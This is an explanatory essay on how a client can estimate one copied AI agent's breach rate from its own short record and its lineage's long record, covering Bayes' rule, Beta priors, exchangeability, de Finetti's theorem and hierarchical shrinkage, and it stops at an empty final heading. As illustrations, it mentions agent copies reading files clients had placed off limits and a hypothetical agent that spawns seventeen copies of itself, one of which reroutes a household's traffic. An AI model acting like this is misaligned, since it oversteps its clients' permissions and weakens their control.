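# Judging one copied mind by the record of its lineage

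## A copy with a short record and a lineage with a long one

When a mind runs as software, its owner can save its state to a file and start other minds from that file. Each copy then builds up its own record of conduct. Anyone deciding how far to trust one copy can look at its record and those of its relatives, but needs a rule for combining them. Statisticians have such rules because they face the same problem when judging one school or one factory batch among many.

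Suppose forty copies of a mind have each done 50 jobs for clients, and 40 of those 2,000 jobs involved a breach of the client's trust, such as reading files the client had told the copy to leave alone. The breach rate is 2%. A forty-first copy, from the same saved state, has done only 10 jobs and committed a breach in one of them. Should a new client who is thinking of hiring this copy estimate its breach rate at 10%, based on its own record, at 2%, based on the other copies' records, or somewhere in between?

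Both extreme answers have some merit. Ten jobs is such a small sample that a copy with a true breach rate of 2% would still have an 18% chance of at least one breach, so bad luck could easily explain what the client sees. But the client is not hiring the other forty copies, and if something has gone wrong with this one since it started, the fault could show only in its own ten jobs.

A *copy* is a mind that someone starts from the saved state of another mind, and the *fork* is when two copies begin to run separately. A *lineage* is one ancestor state and all the copies that descend from it. A *record* is the list of observed jobs and breaches for a copy or a lineage. The client wants to know the copy's *disposition*, its stable tendency to act in a certain way, which here means the rate of breaches it would show over a very long run of jobs. Nobody observes a disposition directly, but the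 records are evidence about it.

### The record before and after the fork

The fork divides the evidence into three parts: the ancestor's record from before the fork, the siblings' records from after it, and the copy's own record from after it. The ancestor's record is also the copy's own past, and if the saved state includes memories, the copy remembers doing the ancestor's jobs. The siblings' records come from jobs that the other copies did while running separately.

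The ancestor's record is equally relevant to every copy in the lineage, so a client can learn from it what to expect of the family but not how one copy differs from another. The siblings' records are relevant to the copy only through what it still shares with them. They are useful because they are long and recent, and so show how minds of this kind behave in the jobs clients are giving out now. A client can learn whether the copy differs from the rest only from the copy's own record, which is empty on the day of the fork.

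In the example, the ancestor has no observed jobs, so the client is weighing 2,000 jobs by the copy's siblings against ten by the copy itself. The client is trying to predict what this copy will do next, which is a separate question from whether a copy deserves blame for what its ancestor did.

### What the saved state contains

How much the relatives' conduct reveals depends on what was in the copied file. A language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots and agents, has *weights*, billions of numbers set during training that determine how the system turns input into output. A working agent also has standing instructions (the "system prompt"), tools, and a memory of earlier work. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that someone copying an agent can copy the weights alone, the weights with the system prompt, or the entire conversation so far.

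Copies that share only weights have the same tendencies from training, but one may be instructed not to open private files while another has no such rule. Copies that also share instructions start out under the same rules but have different memories. Full copies share memories as well, so they start out identical. Two full copies would continue to think the same thoughts if they received identical inputs and no random fluctuation intervened. The forty-one copies in the example are full copies.

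Large families of copies already exist. Arbel and colleagues describe AI systems that span millions of instances, or separately running processes. They cite Kimi K2.5, a model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a single task. Instances of one model share the same weights and often the same instructions, but usually not the same memories, so they are copies in a weaker sense than the forty-one.

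Engineers do not agree on which of these layers is the agent. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define a persistent agent as its identity, its private memory and its "body" of code, prompts and tools. They treat the language model as a replaceable part, like the server. In one of their cases, an agent moved from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude and kept its identity, memory and task history. They note that their results do not establish that an agent behaves the same way after such a move. This matters to a client because a different model may have earned the agent's spotless record. The agent's identifier is no safer as a guide, since if someone copies the agent's directory onto two servers, both copies carry the same identifier.

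Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) take a more radical position in *Dissociative Identity*, arguing that reputation is structurally inapplicable to agents. They describe an agent as an assembly of changeable modules, any of which may alter its behaviour. They compare giving it a reputation to giving a credit score to a person with dissociative identity disorder, because the score attaches to a name while the actor behind the name may differ from one dealing to the next. They recommend relying on constraints and real-time monitoring instead.

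Part of this argument does not apply to the client's problem. Hu and colleagues treat reputation as both a source of information and a sanction that keeps the rated party honest, and some of their eight preconditions (that the loss of reputation hurts, that others learn from the punishment) concern only the sanction. A client estimating a breach rate needs only the information. The precondition that does apply is what they call behavioural continuity, which requires past behaviour to predict future behaviour. Continuity comes in degrees, and where it is partial, the client should give the record less weight rather than discard it.

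### Which unit to judge

Arbel and colleagues approach the question from law. In their opening story, set in 2030, an AI agent trying to speed up a home internet connection starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from several other companies. One of these systems routes the household's traffic through a defence contractor's network. The original and its copies might count as one agent, because they began identical, or as eighteen, because each has its own task and memory.

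Arbel and colleagues distinguish two necessary kinds of identification. "Thin" identification ties an AI's action to a responsible human. "Thick" identification sorts the AI systems themselves into lasting agents with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on an agent it will deter. To show that the right unit to punish depends on how goals are structured, they imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a town where Anna gets the blame for whatever either does. If Betty cares nothing for Anna, punishing Anna will not restrain Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, the law has to punish them together, as one.

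That test seems good for deterrence but poor for prediction. Suppose the twins are wholly selfish and so count as two agents. Betty's habits may still be very like Anna's, in which case Anna's conduct is evidence about Betty. To estimate Betty's disposition from Anna's conduct, we need to know how similar the twins are in the behaviour at issue, and they can be similar even if a court treats them as separate agents.

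In a simulation in *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026), sixteen providers of route planning and sixteen exact copies of their planners served eight customers, who posted 64 tasks. Gurney and Morstatter ran the simulation under three sets of rules, which treated each copy as a new independent supplier, as extra capacity that the original provider licensed out, or as a successor that shared its source's duties without inheriting its balance. The number of economic participants was 40, 24 and 40 respectively, and the rules also changed who owned the copies and who got paid. The work, including the routes and completion times, stayed the same. Every task succeeded, so the simulation doesn't show how a failure should count against a copy's relatives, and Gurney and Morstatter leave open when a copy should inherit a reputation.

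Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, remark that it may be unclear whether an exact copy is a new person or a further instance of the old one. The client can leave that question open. They need to estimate the disposition of the copy that will do the work, and the lineage's record is evidence about it.

### Hanson's clans

In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes how a society of copies might use one another's histories. He imagines an economy that runs on "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains. A newly copied em has exactly the same memories and mental habits as the em it was copied from, and their experiences diverge from then on. All the em copies of one human form a *clan*, which is in effect a lineage with the first scan as its ancestor. Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people now trust families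 or identical twins, and he therefore expects clans to serve as units of finance, liability and politics. In his scenario, ems also want reliable records of their copy history.

An em gets a good picture of its own future by watching older copies in the same job. Hanson adds that clan experience helps ems guess who would be a receptive partner. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) illustrates this with Elon Musk number 2,633,590, who looks up what happens when Musks ask out Taylor Swifts and finds that the Swifts are receptive 87.35% of the time. Like a client who puts the forty-first copy at 2%, this Musk uses the clan's rate and ignores anything peculiar to the two individuals.

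Even copying only a person's genes supports some inference of this kind. *What If Everyone Was A Clone?*, an essay on gwern.net, describes a clan of genetic clones as an "ongoing longitudinal study" of its own members. A clan prone to coeliac disease would watch for it from birth. Clones share genes but not memories, so a clan's history is a better guide to a member's risk of such a disease than to whether that member will keep a promise.

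Hanson also saw that the inference has limits. In *Help Me Imagine*, an Overcoming Bias post he wrote while working on the book, he asks readers to picture a close-knit workplace that has had a hundred exact copies for five years. Members might want statistics on how many copies of their marriage have lasted. If a few copies of one spouse ran away, all the copies of the other spouse might start to worry. But you learn little from a copy whose life has become too different from yours, and nothing new from one that does exactly what you do, except perhaps that your actions are not random.

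These are forecasts based on standard economics and the assumption that ems keep a human psychology. Hanson does not claim to know whether an em's identity fades gradually or in steps as copies grow apart, but he expects newly copied teams to form distinct cultures quickly. That is a reason to doubt that a clan's average stays a good guide to its members for long.

### The probability needed

To turn "somewhere in between" into a number, the client needs a little probability theory. The *prior* is the set of probabilities that the client gives to the possible breach rates before looking at the copy's own ten jobs. The *likelihood* of a rate is the probability that a copy with that rate would produce the record in question. Bayes' rule combines them into the *posterior*, the probabilities after looking:

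posterior probability of a rate ∝ prior probability of the rate × likelihood of the rate

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to": the client multiplies, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the copy's breach rate is either 2% or 10%. One breach in ten jobs has probability 10 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹ = 0.167 at the lower rate and 10 × 0.10 × 0.90⁹ = 0.387 at the higher. This result is therefore 2.3 times as likely at the higher rate, which is only weak evidence for it. A client who had thought the two rates equally likely would now give the higher one a probability of 70% and expect breaches in 7.6% of future jobs. A client who had given the higher rate only a 10% chance because of the siblings' record would raise that to 21% and expect breaches in 3.6%. The clients reach different estimates from the same ten jobs because the lineage's record informed only the second client's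 prior.

A real breach rate can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the client needs a prior over the whole range. The usual choice is the Beta distribution, Beta(*a*, *b*), which has mean *a*/(*a* + *b*). The client can read *a* and *b* as the numbers of breaches and clean jobs in an imagined past record. If the copy then commits *k* breaches in *n* real jobs, the client adds *k* to *a* and *n* − *k* to *b*, which gives the posterior Beta(*a* + *k*, *b* + *n* − *k*). This works because the prior density at a rate *p* is proportional to *p*^(*a*−1) × (1 − *p*)^(*b*−1), and the likelihood is proportional to *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*k*), so multiplying them adds the exponents.

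The client also needs to know how uncertain an estimate is. *Variance* is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the rate. For a Beta distribution with mean *m*, the variance is *m*(1 − *m*)/(*a* + *b* + 1), which falls as the number of jobs grows.

A Beta(1, 1) prior treats all breach rates as equally likely. Updating it on the copy's ten jobs alone gives Beta(2, 10), with a mean of 16.7% and a standard deviation of 10.3 percentage points. The mean is above the observed 10% because the prior is equivalent to two extra jobs, one with a breach, and this has a large effect when there are only ten real jobs. Updating the same prior on the siblings' 2,000 jobs gives Beta(41, 1961), with a mean of 2.05% and a standard deviation of 0.32 percentage points.

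That last distribution describes a single rate for all forty siblings, assuming they share one. A client who uses it unchanged as the prior for the forty-first copy assumes that this copy has the same rate, and the ten jobs move the estimate only from 2.05% to 2.09%. A client who doubts that assumption can keep the prior's mean but reduce the number of imagined jobs behind it. For example, Beta(20, 980) and Beta(2, 98) both have a mean of 2%, but the first represents 1,000 imagined jobs and has a standard deviation of 0.44 percentage points, while the second represents 100 and has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The total *a* + *b* is called the *prior weight*, κ, and is the number of the copy's own jobs that would count as much as the lineage's record.

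Jøsang and Ismail used this arithmetic in their 2002 Beta Reputation System, which rates parties who deal with each other online. Hu and colleagues object that the system assumes the probability distribution of a party's behaviour never changes. The client makes that assumption even when using only the copy's own ten jobs. To include the siblings' 2,000 jobs, the client must also assume that a breach by one copy is evidence about another.

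## What justifies treating copies as interchangeable evidence

A client who uses the siblings' 2,000 jobs as evidence about the forty-first copy is making a judgment of symmetry, which statisticians call *exchangeability*. Write 1 for a job with a breach and 0 for a clean one. The outcomes X₁, …, Xₙ are exchangeable for the client if rearranging a pattern never changes its probability:

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = P(X₁ = x_π(1), …, Xₙ = x_π(n)) for every reordering π of the numbers 1 to n

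To treat copies as interchangeable, a client who knows there was one breach in three jobs must think it equally likely that the breach came first, second or third. Bernardo and Smith (2000), in *Modelling*, a chapter of their textbook on Bayesian theory, describe this as judging the labels "uninformative". The client can test this for copies by asking whether they would change any bet on learning that someone had swapped the name tags of copies 7 and 23.

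### Neither identical nor independent

Exchangeable things can differ a great deal. Gelman (2022), in *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling*, recalls a 1972 dispute in which the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected to an exchangeable prior for schools because schools differ widely. Gelman answers that Kempthorne had confused "exchangeable" with "identical". Exchangeability depends on whether you know which ones are different. *BDA3 Chapter 5 Exercise 6*, a solution to a textbook problem, considers the divorce rates of eight American states, including Utah and Nevada. The reader expects those two to be unusual but does not know which rates are theirs, so the prior for the eight has to be exchangeable. In the same way, a client can be sure that three of the forty siblings are untrustworthy and still treat all forty as exchangeable, as long as the client has no evidence about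 which three they are.

Exchangeable outcomes are usually not independent. Bernardo and Smith note that if outcomes are independent, nobody can learn about later ones from earlier ones. *Chance is in the Map, not the Territory*, a forum post, illustrates this with marbles drawn from an urn. If the draws were independent, you would learn nothing about the next one from a hundred reds in a row.

If a client thinks a copy's breach rate is equally likely to be 2% or 10%, the probability of a breach in the first job is 6%. The probability of a breach in both of the first two jobs is (0.02² + 0.10²)/2 = 0.52%, so after a breach in the first job, the probability of a breach in the second is 0.52/6 = 8.7%. The client's probabilities don't depend on the order of the jobs, but the result of each job is evidence about the other.

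### De Finetti's theorem

Around 1930 the Italian actuary Bruno de Finetti proved that exchangeability always has this form. If someone judges an endless sequence of yes/no outcomes exchangeable, then there is a probability distribution Q such that, for any *n* outcomes with *k* breaches among them,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dQ(θ)

Here θ is the long-run share of breaches, and Q is the client's belief distribution over θ. If the client knew θ, each job would be an independent draw with probability θ of a breach, and this pattern would have probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Since the client does not know θ, the integral averages this probability over the possible values of θ, weighted by Q.

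Bernardo and Smith's proof starts from a longer run of N jobs containing K breaches. By exchangeability, all arrangements of those breaches are equally likely, so the first *n* jobs are like *n* balls drawn without replacement from an urn of N balls, K of them marked. As N grows, replacing the balls makes less and less difference, and the draws approach independent draws at the fixed rate K/N.

A client who treats the jobs as symmetric will therefore reason as if there were a hidden breach rate, without having to assume one. Q is the client's prior over that rate, and the Beta distribution is one possible choice for it.

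*The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications* (Bernardo, 1996) stresses that the theorem proves a prior Q must exist but doesn't specify which one. A client whose Q puts all its weight on 2% has exchangeable beliefs but will learn nothing from any record.

### Jobs within a copy and dispositions across copies

The client's evidence has two levels, and the symmetry may hold at one and fail at the other. Within a single copy, the client may think it makes no difference which job came first. The theorem then gives copy *i* an unknown rate θᵢ, which is its disposition. Across copies, the client may think it makes no difference which copy has which disposition. Bernardo and Smith's example is an engineer who runs pass/fail tests on several similar types of component and judges their long-run success rates exchangeable. A more general form of the theorem, for quantities that can take any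 value, then gives a model in three layers:

- copy *i* commits a breach in each job with probability θᵢ
- θ₁, θ₂, … are independent draws from a distribution G
- G is itself unknown and has a prior

This is a *hierarchical model*. The centre of G is the lineage's typical breach rate, and its spread is how much the copies' rates differ. The siblings' records are evidence about the forty-first copy only through what the client learns from them about G.

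Exchangeable dispositions are a weaker assumption than exchangeable jobs across the whole lineage. If only dispositions are exchangeable, the client can swap two jobs within copy 7's record, or the whole records of copy 7 and copy 23, but not one job of copy 7 with one job of copy 23. Suppose each copy's breach rate is independently 2% or 10%, with even chances, and copies A and B do two jobs each. The probability that A commits two breaches and B none is 0.46%, while the probability that each commits a breach in its first job only is 0.30%. The first pattern is more likely because breaches cluster in particular copies when dispositions differ. A client who treated the four jobs as one exchangeable sequence would have to give both patterns the same probability, since each has two breaches in four jobs.

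*Pooling* means using other copies' records to estimate one copy's disposition. Treating all 2,010 jobs as one sequence is complete pooling, and it gives the estimate of 2.09%. Bernardo and Smith list other beliefs a person might hold about two sequences. Learning the rate of one might not change the person's beliefs about the other, which rules out pooling. The person might be certain that one rate exceeds the other, or might assign some definite probability to the two rates being exactly equal. For full copies, equal rates would mean that nothing relevant has changed since the fork.

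### Finite families and the corrupt copy

Every lineage is finite, so the client needs to know how far off de Finetti's theorem can be for a finite sequence. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) gives a bound. If *n* exchangeable outcomes each have *c* possible values, some mixture of de Finetti's kind gives probabilities for any *k* of them that are off by at most 2*ck*/*n*, or 4*k*/*n* for yes/no outcomes. For ten copies out of 10,000, that is 0.4 percentage points. For ten out of 41, it is 98 points, which is too loose to be useful.

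Fortunately, *n* is the number of copies the client could treat alike, which may be far more than the number running. An owner can start any number of copies from a saved file, so the client can usually regard the forty-one as the start of a very long series.

Even when copies are exchangeable, the good records of some can count against the others if the client knows something about a fixed set of copies. Suppose a log shows that one file transfer failed, but not which one, so exactly one of 100 copies is corrupt. The copies are exchangeable because each is equally likely to be the corrupt one, with a 1% chance. An inspector then examines fifty copies and finds them all clean. The corrupt copy must be among the other fifty, so the chance for each of those rises from 1% to 2%. After 98 clean results, it would be 50% for each of the last two.

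An unknown shared rate θ cannot produce this result. Under de Finetti's formula, the covariance of two outcomes (a measure of whether they tend to occur together) equals the variance of θ and so cannot be negative. Clean siblings can then only lower a copy's chance of being corrupt or leave it unchanged. Here the covariance is 0 − 0.01² = −0.0001, because each copy has a 0.01 chance of being corrupt and two copies are never both corrupt.

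The client also cannot extend the hundred copies, exactly one of which is corrupt, to a longer exchangeable series. If 101 copies were exchangeable, every hundred of them would have to contain exactly one corrupt copy. This is impossible, because if one of the 101 were corrupt, leaving it out would leave a hundred clean copies, and if two were corrupt, leaving out a clean copy would leave two corrupt ones in the hundred. Bernardo and Smith prove the same result for a set of three.

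The mixture is still accurate for small samples. If the client looks at two of the hundred and treats each as independently corrupt with a 1% chance, no probability is off by more than 0.02 percentage points. The mixture becomes inaccurate once the inspector has checked a large part of the set.

Whether clean siblings raise or lower the estimated chance that a copy is corrupted depends on what the client knows about the source of the corruption. If every act of copying carries a known, independent risk of 1%, fifty clean siblings leave the next copy's chance at 1%. If the client does not know the risk and starts from a Beta(1, 99) prior, which also has a mean of 1%, fifty clean siblings lower that chance to 1/150, or 0.67%. The chance rises only if the client knows something about the total number of corrupted copies.

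That knowledge need not be certain. Bernardo and Smith describe a model in which a sample probably has no aberrant member and otherwise has exactly one. If there is an 80% chance that exactly one of the hundred copies is corrupt and a 20% chance that none is, fifty clean results raise the chance that any given remaining copy is corrupt from 0.8% to 1.3%. But clients will probably know that copying is risky more often than they know how many copies went wrong, so clean siblings should usually count in a copy's favour.

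### Known differences

The client often knows how the copies differ. Some forked in January and others in June, some book travel while others handle medical files, and the owner may have edited a few of them. Lindley and Novick (1979) provide the concept for this case in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*, published in the *Annals of Statistics* in 1981. They treat inference as a step from data on a set of units to a statement about one further unit, so the inference depends on which units the new one belongs with. Units are exchangeable in X *given* Y = *y* if, among units that all have the value *y*, relabelling does not change the joint probability of their X values. A client can thus treat edited copies as interchangeable with one another, and unedited copies likewise, without treating the two groups as interchangeable.

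Saarela, Stephens and Moodie (2020) give the corresponding version of de Finetti's theorem in *The role of exchangeability in causal inference*. Each combination of known characteristics defines a group with its own unknown rate, and the client needs only the numbers of jobs and breaches in each group. Q becomes a joint distribution over all the rates, so one group's record can still be evidence about another's rate.

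With many characteristics the groups become tiny, and it is easier to put the differences into a regression as *covariates*. For copy *i* in job *j*:

log(θᵢⱼ / (1 − θᵢⱼ)) = α + β₁ × (months since fork) + β₂ × (private files) + β₃ × (edited) + uᵢ

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a breach, which can take any value, whereas a rate must lie between 0 and 1. "Private files" and "edited" are 1 if true and 0 if not. Each β is the effect of one known difference, and the client estimates it from the whole lineage. The last term, uᵢ, is whatever else is peculiar to copy *i*. The client now has to judge only the uᵢ terms exchangeable, not the dispositions themselves. Gelman recommends this approach in general, treating a failure of exchangeability as structure to put into the model.

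### The original, the accused and the supervisor

If the copying was exact, the original and the copy were in the same state at the fork, so learning which is which reveals nothing about their dispositions at that moment. Whether a mind is the original or a copy matters when other differences accompany that status. Only a copy can have errors from a faulty transfer. The original may keep its old clients while the copies work for strangers, and a copy that learns it is a copy may behave differently. If the owner copied only the weights, the original also has memories that the copies lack.

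In those cases the client should treat the copies as exchangeable with one another and put the original in a group of its own. Because that group has only one member, no amount of data can separate the effect of being the original from whatever else is peculiar to that mind. The client has to judge the size of the effect from other knowledge.

Suppose the client is looking at a copy because someone accused it. If the accuser chose the copy at random, it is still exchangeable with its siblings. But if copies that misbehave are more likely to be accused, it is no longer exchangeable with siblings that nobody has accused, and the client should compare it with other accused copies.

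In one of Lindley and Novick's medical examples, a new patient from another city may be exchangeable with earlier patients in how a diagnostic test responds to the disease, but not in how likely the patient is to have it. The doctor can keep the test's error rates but must get the prevalence from another source.

Suppose that in another lineage 10% of the copies were untrustworthy, and that clients complained about 60% of those and about 10% of the rest. A copy that drew a complaint in that lineage had a 40% chance of being untrustworthy. If the client assumes the same complaint rates for this lineage but thinks only 2% of its copies are untrustworthy, the chance is 11%. If the complaint only reports the breach in the copy's ten jobs, that breach is already in its record, and the client must avoid counting it twice.

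The third case is a copy with an unusual role, such as a supervisor with access to all the other copies' passwords. Lindley and Novick point out that exchangeability always concerns a particular quantity, so units can be exchangeable in one quantity but not in another. If the owner chose the supervisor at random, its disposition on the day of the appointment is exchangeable with those of its siblings, but its outcomes are not, because it has opportunities that they never get. If the owner chose it for its good record, even its disposition is no longer exchangeable with theirs. Either way, using the siblings' conduct in ordinary jobs to judge the supervisor requires an assumption about how conduct in those jobs carries over to this one.

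A further advantage of a lottery is that most people, not just the analyst, will accept that a random choice has no connection with anything else that matters. Lindley and Novick mention this in defence of randomised experiments.

### Is exchangeability only ignorance?

This reasoning may seem to describe what the client knows rather than the copies themselves. One commenter on Gelman's post argues that people can treat things as exchangeable only by ignoring the features that distinguish them, since there are always some if you look closely enough. It would be odd if not knowing those features entitled the client to conclude more about a copy.

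Another commenter complains that no evidence can make someone abandon exchangeability once they have adopted it. They must make the same prediction from a scattered pattern of ones as from a solid block of them, if the totals agree. A copy whose breaches all came in its latest jobs would get the same estimate as a copy with the same number of breaches spread over its whole life, although the first may well be getting worse. Schwarz, in *De Finetti's theorem without symmetries?*, makes the same point with a coin that has alternated between heads and tails for twenty flips. Most people would expect the alternation to continue, but exchangeability requires the same forecast as after any other sequence of ten heads and ten tails.

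Subjectivists, who take probabilities to be degrees of belief, accept that exchangeability is a judgment but deny that this makes it arbitrary. Spiegelhalter (2024), in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, says he would feel more justified in giving even odds on a coin he had examined than on one produced by a shady character. People can also test their assumptions against what happens. In his view, de Finetti's theorem shows that someone with exchangeable beliefs should act *as if* objective chances were at work. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "Probability Does Not Exist"*, thinks this "as if" brings back an old confusion, because de Finetti rejected only the idea that probability is an objective property of the world. The client's calculation is the same under both interpretations.

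A client can compare the copies' saved files byte for byte and read the log of edits. If the client finds no difference, the judgment that the copies are exchangeable rests on facts about them, unlike the judgment of a client who never looked. This seems a good answer to the charge that such a judgment rests on ignorance.

The complaint about unlearning is harder to answer. Schwarz suggests dividing one's belief between patterned hypotheses and chance hypotheses, and applying the theorem only to the chance hypotheses. For instance, a client could reserve some probability for the hypothesis that the copy began to go wrong at a certain date. Alternatively, the client could start by assuming exchangeability and drop the assumption if the data don't fit. The second commenter believes Gelman does this himself, though it breaks the strict Bayesian rules. This second approach is probably good enough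 for a client with 2,000 dated jobs to look through.

### Choosing the comparison group

The first commenter on Gelman's post has worked with a large database of clinical trials. He says that if you know only that a trial comes from the database, you can treat it as exchangeable with every other trial there. If you then learn that it is a phase 2 trial, you can treat it as exchangeable with the other phase 2 trials. He calls this a choice about which information to use.

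That choice can decide the client's verdict. Suppose 1,600 of the siblings' jobs were routine, with 8 breaches, and the other 400 involved private files, with 32 breaches. The overall breach rate is still 2%, but the rate is 0.5% for routine jobs and 8% for those with private files. If the forty-first copy's ten jobs all involved private files, a typical sibling would have had a 57% chance of at least one breach in them, so the copy looks ordinary. If all ten were routine, the chance would have been only 5%, so the copy looks suspicious. The overall rate gives 18% in both cases, which is too low for the private files and too high for the routine jobs.

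Lindley and Novick quote the statistician R. A. Fisher, who held that a frequency applies to an individual only if we cannot pick out subgroups with different frequencies. By that standard, a client who knows what kind of jobs the copy did should not use the 2%. But narrower groups contain fewer jobs, and the narrowest, the copy itself, has ten. A client who uses a hierarchical model with covariates doesn't have to choose one group.

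It also limits the damage from a badly chosen group. Gelman argues that if a group's members have little to do with one another, their rates will probably differ widely, and the model will then move each estimate only slightly towards the group's average.

However, more detail is not always better. In Lindley and Novick's main example, 50% of 40 treated patients recovered, compared with 40% of 40 untreated patients. But among the men, 60% of the treated and 70% of the untreated recovered, and among the women, 20% and 30%. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arose because men recovered more often than women with or without treatment, and 30 of the treated patients were men, compared with only 10 of the untreated. A doctor should use the separate figures for men and women and withhold the treatment.

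Lindley and Novick then apply the same numbers to a different example. The treatments become two plant varieties, recovery becomes a high yield, and men and women become tall and short plants. Now the overall figures are the right ones to use, because a plant's height is partly a result of its variety, and a farmer cannot choose the height separately.

The same problem arises when comparing edited copies with unedited ones. If the owner gave the edited copies mostly routine jobs, they may have a lower breach rate overall but a higher one in each kind of job, so the comparison should be within each kind. But if the edit works by making copies less inclined to open private files, looking only at jobs in which a copy opened them would hide the edit's benefit.

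The client cannot tell from the numbers alone which case applies. The computer scientist Judea Pearl criticised Lindley and Novick, arguing that probability theory is not enough for causal reasoning. Saarela and colleagues reply that Lindley and Novick never attempted a full account of causal reasoning. They add that predicting the outcome for one more edited copy requires exchangeability only among edited copies. To conclude that the edit *caused* a difference, one must also judge that swapping which copies received the edit would not have changed the joint probability of the outcomes. An owner deciding whether to edit the rest of the lineage needs to make this second judgment, unlike a client who only wants to hire a copy.

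## How shrinkage weighs the lineage against the individual

In the hierarchical model, the copies' dispositions come from a distribution G, and the spread of G determines how much the siblings' record should count. If all copies have nearly the same breach rate, 2,000 jobs by siblings are much better evidence about the forty-first copy than its own ten jobs. If the rates differ widely, those 2,000 jobs are mostly evidence about the other copies. The client has to compare how much the copies differ with how much chance affects each copy's record.

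### The normal case

The algebra is simplest if both kinds of variation follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Suppose for the moment that the client gives each job a score for carefulness, instead of only noting whether there was a breach. The model then has two levels:

- copy *i*'s disposition θᵢ, here its long-run average score, comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ²
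- the copy's average score over *n* jobs, yᵢ, comes from a normal distribution with mean θᵢ and variance σ²/*n*

Here μ is the lineage mean, τ² is the *between-copy variance*, and σ² is the variance from job to job within one copy. σ² is divided by *n* because luck averages out over a longer record.

By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of a copy's disposition θ is proportional to

exp(−(θ − μ)² / 2τ²) × exp(−(y − θ)² / (2σ²/n))

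The two exponents add up to a quadratic in θ, so the posterior is also normal, and its mean is at its peak. The slope is zero there, which means that

(y − θ) / (σ²/n) = (θ − μ) / τ²

Solving for θ gives the estimate:

estimate = B × μ + (1 − B) × y, where B = (σ²/n) / (σ²/n + τ²)

*Shrinkage* moves an individual's estimate from its own raw average towards the group's average. Here the group is the lineage, and B is the weight on the lineage mean. Suppose a copy's scores vary from job to job with a standard deviation (σ) of 10 points, and dispositions vary between copies with a standard deviation (τ) of 5. After four jobs, σ²/*n* and τ² are both 25, so the client should weight the copy and the lineage equally. After 100 jobs, σ²/*n* is 1 and the lineage gets a weight of only 4%.

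Morris and Lysy (2012), in *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*, show the effect of record length using death rates after heart-bypass surgery at 31 New York hospitals. One hospital lost 3 of 67 patients (4.5%) and another lost 35 of 729 (4.8%). On an index where the state average is about 0 and lower is worse, their raw scores were −2.07 and −2.42. Shrinkage moved the small hospital to −0.15, close to average, but the large one only to −1.03, because 3 deaths among 67 patients could easily be bad luck, while 35 among 729 probably could not.

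If τ² is zero, B is 1 and every copy gets the lineage mean, which is called complete pooling. As τ² grows without limit, B approaches 0 and each copy's estimate approaches its own average, which is called no pooling. Values of B between 0 and 1 give *partial pooling*. *PEBS* (2026) applies the same formula to people who rate AI outputs, with estimates for them ranging from one shared value to a separate value for each rater.

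The client also has to estimate μ, and dividing the lineage's total score by its total jobs is not always the best way. Fairall and Glinnan (2026) derive the weights for a normal model like this one in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*. When the client has no strong prior opinion about μ, each copy's average should count in proportion to its own 1 − B. If the copies hardly differ, this is nearly the same as counting every job equally. If they differ a lot, every copy with a reasonably long record counts about equally, so a single busy sibling cannot dominate the lineage mean. Both methods give the same mean in the example because all forty siblings have done 50 jobs.

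### The prior weight for breaches

A breach either happens or doesn't, so the Beta distribution suits the example better than the normal. If the lineage's breach rate is *m*, a prior with weight κ is Beta(κ*m*, κ(1 − *m*)). After *k* breaches in *n* jobs, the posterior mean is

estimate = (κ × m + k) / (κ + n)

The lineage gets a weight of κ/(κ + *n*) and the copy's own record gets *n*/(κ + *n*). With κ = 100, the forty-first copy's estimate is (100 × 0.02 + 1)/(100 + 10) = 3/110, or 2.7%.

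The prior weight follows from the between-copy variance. A Beta distribution with these parameters has variance *m*(1 − *m*)/(κ + 1), and setting this equal to τ² gives

κ = m(1 − m)/τ² − 1

| Prior weight κ | Standard deviation between copies (τ) | Weight on the lineage | Estimate for the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 (no pooling) | 14 points | 0% | 10.0% |
| 10 | 4.2 points | 50% | 6.0% |
| 100 | 1.4 points | 91% | 2.7% |
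| 1,000 | 0.44 points | 99% | 2.1% |
| unlimited (complete pooling) | 0 | 100% | 2.0% |

The last row is slightly below the earlier 2.09% for complete pooling, because this formula treats the lineage's rate as exactly 2%.

The client's answer of "somewhere in between" now depends on how much breach rates typically differ between copies. If the client thinks the difference is about four percentage points, they should expect breaches in 6% of this copy's jobs. The expected rate falls to 2.1% if they think the difference is less than half a point, and they can then almost ignore the breach.

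The normal and Beta formulas both give the prior a weight of σ²/τ², where σ² is the average job-to-job variance within a copy. For breaches, that variance is *m*(1 − *m*) − τ², and dividing it by τ² gives exactly κ. Under either formula, the lineage and the copy count equally once the copy has done κ jobs.

Actuaries use the same rule to set premiums. In 1967 the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann published a formula for a policyholder with *n* years of claims. The premium is *Z* times the policyholder's own average plus 1 − *Z* times the average for the whole portfolio, where *Z* = *n*/(*n* + *K*) and *K* is the variance within policyholders divided by the variance between them. Actuaries call *Z* the *credibility* of the policyholder's record, and *K* is the same quantity as κ. Bühlmann showed, without assuming a normal or Beta distribution, that this formula has the lowest expected squared error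 of any estimate that is a constant plus a weighted sum of the policyholder's results.

### Estimating κ from the siblings

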